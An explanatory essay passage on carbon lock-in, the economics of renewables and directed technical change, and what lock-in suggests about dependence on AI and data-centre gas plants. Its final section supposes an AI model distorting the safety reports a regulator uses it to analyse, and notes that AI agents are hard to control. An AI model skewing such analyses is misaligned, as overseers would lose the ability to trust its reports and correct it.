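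Whether fossil fuels persist because of lock-in or lower cost also depends on whose costs are counted. The Star's *US economy to gain from pivot back to fossil fuels* (2025) reports a Bloomberg Economics projection to 2050 in which the United States gains from selling more fossil fuel and avoiding green regulation, while countries still pursuing the transition lose. Fossil fuels can cost one country less because other countries bear much of the damage.

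### Why cheap power can earn low profits

The geographer Brett Christophers bases his argument in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024) on that last row. He says governments have focused on the cost of renewable power when they should have focused on its profitability. Oil companies have typically wanted returns of 15% or more on new fields, while BP told investors in 2023 that it expected 6–8% from wind and solar.

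Solar farms in the same region produce at the same time, and because they have no fuel to pay for, they will sell for almost nothing rather than switch off. Each new farm therefore lowers the price for all the others. In 2024 the average wholesale price in Germany was about €79 per megawatt-hour, but solar power earned only about €46, and prices fell below zero in 457 hours. Gas plants are partly protected against higher fuel prices because they often set the market price, so their income tends to rise when gas becomes more expensive.

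World Commerce Review's *Building coalitions for climate transition* concludes the opposite, that clean technologies offer better returns than coal or gas. It adds that investors put ten times as much into renewables as into fossil-fuel electricity. The two views are compatible if a solar farm earns a higher return than a new coal plant but a lower one than a new oilfield. An oil company choosing between solar power and drilling would then keep drilling, while a pension fund that wanted a steady 7% would buy the solar farm.

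Low profits are also partly a sign of success, because competition passes lower costs on to customers. Christophers's argument about risk is stronger. Few banks will lend cheaply to a project with an unpredictable income, so most developers want a long contract at a fixed price. He argues that renewable power still depends on government support even where it is cheap, and he favours public ownership. Guaranteed prices already remove much of the risk, though they cost customers money when market prices are low.

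Wholesale electricity markets developed around plants that burn fuel, so solar's low profits reflect institutional lock-in as well as cost. The cost of finance may be a bigger obstacle in poor countries. Economists studied this, along with innovation and carbon pricing, for Brazil's roadmap, according to STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics. The University of Chicago published the resulting report, *The Economics of Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026), in November.

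### Research follows past research

Competition and lock-in are less separate than they look if history helped decide which technology is cheaper today. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they go where an invention will earn more. In simplified form, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

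(*A*c / *A*d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

*A*c and *A*d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of machines in production, set at one third in the model. ε measures how easily users can swap one kind of energy for the other. If ε is above 1, the more advanced technology attracts more research, so its lead grows.

Suppose ε is 3 and dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology. Clean research then earns (1/2)^(4/3), or about 40%, of what dirty research earns, so every scientist works on dirty technology. To get them to switch, a government would have to multiply the reward for clean research by about 2.5. If it waits ten years while dirty technology improves by 2% a year, it would have to multiply the reward by about 3.3. Once clean technology is more productive, scientists choose it anyway and the government can end the subsidy.

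As Sarkis summarises the result, a carbon tax and temporary research subsidies can redirect innovation without ending growth, provided clean and fossil energy are close enough substitutes. CCCEP's *Path dependence, innovation and the economics of climate change* similarly advises governments to intervene early, because delay raises the eventual cost, and to expect the intervention to end. Temporary support may still last a long time, as solar power needed some form of public support for most of six decades. Solar power is also not always a close substitute for gas, because panels generate little electricity in a dark week.

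Acemoglu and colleagues later applied the idea to American shale gas. Cheap gas cut emissions at first by replacing coal, but it also made clean research less rewarding, and patents for clean electricity fell relative to those for fossil fuels. In their model the boom could raise emissions in the long run.

The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tracked the patents of about 3,400 firms and inventors. Firms sell in different countries and so face different fuel prices, which let the researchers compare how they responded. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Firms that had patented more combustion technology in the past also patented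 more of it later. In the researchers' simulation, a fuel price 40% above its 2005 level would have let clean patents catch up with combustion patents by about 2020.

Patents are a rough measure of progress, and a firm's past may partly reflect talents that would have led it in the same direction anyway. Still, if these results are roughly right, petrol cars had a low price in 2005 partly because of a century of engine research. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is unreliable for young technologies for the same reason. Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter argues that the cheapest way to cut a tonne of emissions today is often not the cheapest way to start a larger change. In 2000, insulating a house might have looked like a better buy than a solar panel, but only buying the panel would have helped make later panels cheaper.

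### Telling the explanations apart

Neither explanation covers every sector or period.

| Case | Better explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul flights | Competition | Batteries are too heavy |
| New coal and gas plants before about 2010 | Competition, with damage unpriced | Solar power and storage cost far more |
| New coal and gas plants now | Mixed | Solar is usually cheaper to build, but reliability, finance and rules still matter |
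| Old American coal plants with regulated owners | Lock-in | Similar plants close sooner under other rules |
| Petrol cars | Competition until batteries became cheap | Electric sales have since grown quickly |
| Car-dependent suburbs | Lock-in | Residents cannot move the streets |

Wagner (2026), in *Why the Fossil-Fuel Endgame Doesn’t Require a COP Consensus*, writes that the energy transition is moving faster than ever despite the failed talks in Antalya, though still not fast enough. The competition view predicts rapid change after costs fall. Such change is hard to reconcile with any version of lock-in in which institutions can hold back a cheaper rival indefinitely, although Unruh expected only delay.

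Researchers can separate the explanations by comparing plants that face similar costs but different rules. Davis and Weber came close to this when they compared regulated and unregulated American plants, since fuel prices cannot easily explain why the regulated ones stayed open longer. Researchers could also study new plants. If utilities choose gas even where a bid for solar power with enough storage would provide an equally reliable supply for less, cost is not the reason.

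A temporary oil price shock is another way to test whether history matters as well as cost. If costs alone decide what people buy, electric car sales should return to their old level when the shock ends. Some of the increase should last if history also matters, because there will be more charging points, mechanics and second-hand electric cars than before. Electric car sales jumped in several countries in the first month of the 2026 oil crisis, and tanker traffic through Hormuz had recovered by late November. If sales stay high in the places where they rose most, even after petrol prices and subsidies return to their earlier levels, that would be good evidence for path dependence, this time in favour of the newer technology.

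## What carbon lock-in suggests about dependence on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) could add to carbon lock-in because companies are building gas plants to power data centres, and those plants could burn gas for decades. Several writers have also compared AI with energy systems, and some warn of AI dependence, in which institutions can no longer do their work without AI systems or their suppliers, or can do so only at high cost.

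### Gas plants for data centres

In mid-2026, American developers were planning or building 378 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, enough to enlarge the country's gas fleet by about two thirds. Half of this, 189 gigawatts, was for plants that would mainly supply data centres (Martos, 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). At the end of 2025, the figure for such plants was 97 gigawatts (Chacko, 2026, *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*).

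Most of these plants may never be built. Only 16.9 gigawatts of the data-centre capacity was under construction, and more than half of the projects had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Historically, about 30% of proposed American gas projects have reached operation, according to Michael Thomas, founder of the market tracker Cleanview, cited in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*.

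The table shows the plants' estimated committed emissions if they run at 60% of capacity for 30 years and emit 0.358 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the figure for gas plants in Rhoden's model.

| Data-centre gas capacity that operates | Gigawatts | Emissions over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only what was under construction in mid-2026 | 16.9 | 1.0 billion tonnes |
| 30% of all proposals | 57 | 3.2 billion tonnes |
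| All proposals | 189 | 10.7 billion tonnes |

The last figure is about 7% of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. Actual emissions per megawatt-hour would probably be higher, because nearly half of the data-centre proposals use engines or simple turbines, which are less efficient but can be delivered sooner. The first row is probably out of date, because *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the capacity under construction at data centres' own power plants roughly quadrupled between June and October.

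Forecasts of demand have changed just as fast. In early 2024, American utilities' forecasts implied that data centres would use about 400 terawatt-hours a year by 2035. By March 2026, the forecasts for 2035 implied about 1,350, according to S&P Global. Developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site, so the forecasts may count some of this demand more than once.

Developers can cancel their plants before construction starts if the expected demand fails to appear, and nothing is locked in. Once a plant is built, its cost is sunk. A grid-connected plant with fuel costs of $20 per megawatt-hour can run profitably whenever electricity sells for more, even if the data centre it was meant for has closed. This could cut emissions by replacing coal power or raise them by discouraging new solar farms. If a regulated utility owns the plant, the utility's customers may have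 to keep paying for it. A plant with no grid connection would have no other customers if its data centre closed, so its owner would lose more money but the emissions would stop.

Strong demand could also prolong the use of gas. Many data center developers are building their own gas plants because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. The research firm BloombergNEF warns that plants meant to be temporary could keep running after the data centers connect to the grid, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

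### Who compares AI with fossil fuels

The ethicists Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022) apply the theory of carbon lock-in to AI in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. They argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, like roads or wiring. It is built into other systems, and people mostly notice it when it breaks. When Facebook, which uses AI to select posts and advertisements, went down in 2021, many businesses in Ghana could not operate. Robbins and van Wynsberghe want governments and companies to measure the environmental impact of AI, from mining minerals to scrapping old hardware, before they come to depend on it.

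Their argument shows why a society that relied on AI would keep needing electricity and minerals. It is weaker on carbon, because a data centre can switch to clean electricity without replacing its chips. They reject technology companies' use of renewable power as a solution, arguing that all energy use matters in a climate emergency. But the carbon lock-in here comes from the gas plant, and AI could run without that plant.

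A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons for AI from energy policy, though it does not argue that AI will become locked in. It recommends guarding against even unlikely catastrophes, making sure that communities benefit from what companies build there, saving some of the profits for the public, and helping workers who lose their jobs. It suggests saving the profits by taxing AI and investing the money in a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska have done with oil revenue.

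*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with such a fund. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of the work, that need weakens. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt AI, so this can happen even if none of them wants people to lose influence and no AI system seeks power. If the state then supports people out of AI profits, they depend on a state that no longer needs their work, taxes or cooperation.

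The paper never discusses carbon lock-in or the difficulty of giving up fossil fuels, though it is sometimes grouped with warnings about lock-in. Its nearest examples are the tobacco industry's lobbying and "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore rely less on taxpayers. The second example is about how oil money affects a government, not why economies keep burning oil. Norway suggests that this effect is avoidable, though it was an established democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

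*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Public opposition could interrupt that advance. Resources cites a report that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of American data-centre investment, and says more than a dozen states have considered moratoria on new data centres.

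### Heavy debts and short-lived chips

Data centres, like power stations, need large investments before they earn any money. The largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Bank of England estimates reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others.

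The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that these companies want to become too big to fail. It thinks public support for data centres and chips will entrench the companies and the expensive way they have chosen to build AI. It compares the situation to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, and does not mention carbon lock-in.

The Bank's figures support part of this argument. If many lenders and pension funds stand to lose money, a government has a reason to protect the industry. But heavy borrowing makes the industry fragile, since lenders may stop lending if AI earns less than they expect. Bankruptcies would not necessarily end society's dependence on AI, because new owners could buy the data centres cheaply and keep them running.

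Chips also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than power plants. The large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. If a company replaces its equipment evenly over six years, about 17% is due for replacement each year, compared with 2.5% for power plants that last 40 years. The company has to keep deciding to buy new equipment, whereas the owner of an old coal plant can keep it running with fuel and upkeep. The buildings last much longer than the chips, as do the power lines and gas plants that the AI industry shares with the energy industry.

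### Changing suppliers

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee warned about American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Most of the concern is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees' chairmen compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

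In their foreword, the chairmen describe a general pattern they see in foreign technology, where removal takes several years and costs taxpayers billions, and give Huawei as an example. They wrote that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes them as applying the warning about years and billions to the models. The chairmen also said that models are harder to trace than equipment, because developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

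Months are a short time compared with the life of a power plant. Airbnb uses a customised Chinese model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). To replace it, Airbnb would have to customise and test another model, but it could keep the old one running in the meantime. The model runs on computers in the United States, and Airbnb has not paid a Chinese developer for it, so the developer cannot switch it off or raise its price. The developer could, however, withhold later versions or charge for them.

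AI can also make it easier to leave other technologies. Jarred Sumner, creator of the software project Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic owns Bun, so it had an interest in a good result. Software is also a favourable case, because automated tests can quickly show whether a new version behaves like the old one. Still, a company that once put off leaving a supplier because its code would take years to rewrite may no longer have that reason to wait. Energy has no equivalent, since an old coal plant does not make it cheaper to build a wind farm.

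### Leaving AI altogether

A company that can easily change suppliers may still be unable to manage without AI. Suppose an insurer used to pay 200 people $60,000 each a year to handle claims, or $12 million. It now employs 20 of them, for $1.2 million a year, to check an AI system that costs $2 million a year. A rival system costs $1.6 million a year and would cost $300,000 to test, so the insurer would recover the cost of switching in nine months.

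Giving up AI would raise the insurer's yearly costs from $3.2 million to $12 million. Most of that difference reflects ordinary competition, since AI does the job more cheaply. The part due to lock-in is the increase, after adoption, in the most the insurer would pay for AI. Before adopting it, the insurer would have paid up to $10.8 million a year. Now, going back would also mean recruiting and training 180 people. If that costs $30,000 each and the insurer spreads it over three years, it adds $1.8 million a year to the cost of going back, so the insurer would now pay up to $12.6 million a year for AI.

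As long as several suppliers compete, the insurer will pay far less than either limit. Lock-in would matter most if something affected all the suppliers at once, such as a chip shortage or a fault that many models share. The Bank of England warns that AI is already making financial firms more interconnected through "common technologies and providers". Going back would also become more expensive as experienced staff retire, leaving fewer people to train their successors.

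Some early evidence suggests that people lose skills, or do not acquire them, when they use AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

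Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. But engineers who used AI to get explanations tended to do better than those who simply had it write the code. The test came soon after the task, so it is weak evidence about skills over a career.

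Kulveit and colleagues describe how such losses could begin before AI is able to take over a job. If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to use AI. Adaptive expectations helped petrol cars in a similar way, when buyers chose them partly because they expected petrol cars to stay in use. But a society can lose a skill without much harm if the replacement stays reliable and available, as when most people forgot how to do long division.

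### Who would defend AI

AI companies have started to lobby as other incumbents do. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The industry is not united, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Its influence also has bounds. Many technology companies wanted a ten-year limit on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill that also cut clean-energy tax credits.

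The AI industry lacks one of the fossil-fuel industry's strongest assets, the support of organised workers. Miners' unions won coal support in parties of the left as well as the right. A data centre employs few people once it is built, and many workers see AI as a threat to their jobs. The AI industry could still gain allies among shareholders and among towns that come to rely on its taxes. It also shares an interest with fossil-fuel producers in building more power plants. AI Now notes that President Trump cited demand from data centres in an April 2025 order to expand coal mining.

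A more basic difference is that AI can do some of the work of the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. People did all the work of defending the fossil industry, from writing legal arguments to running advertising campaigns. An AI system could draft a regulation or advise a minister on what the law requires. Kulveit and colleagues think such work may become too complex for people to review properly, so checking it could require more AI.

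An energy company that keeps its costs secret already has an advantage over its regulator, as FirstEnergy Solutions did in Ohio. An AI company could have a further advantage if its regulator used the company's own model to analyse its safety reports, because the model could distort the results even if nobody intended it to. The Bank of England says recent incidents have shown how hard it can be to control AI agents, individually or in groups. Those incidents do not show that AI has weakened a regulator. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not document a case.

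AI could also strengthen regulators by reading company filings that they have too few staff to examine. A regulator worried about relying on one company's model could compare that model's answers with a rival model's. But this would give less protection than it seems to if both models were trained on similar data and made the same mistakes.
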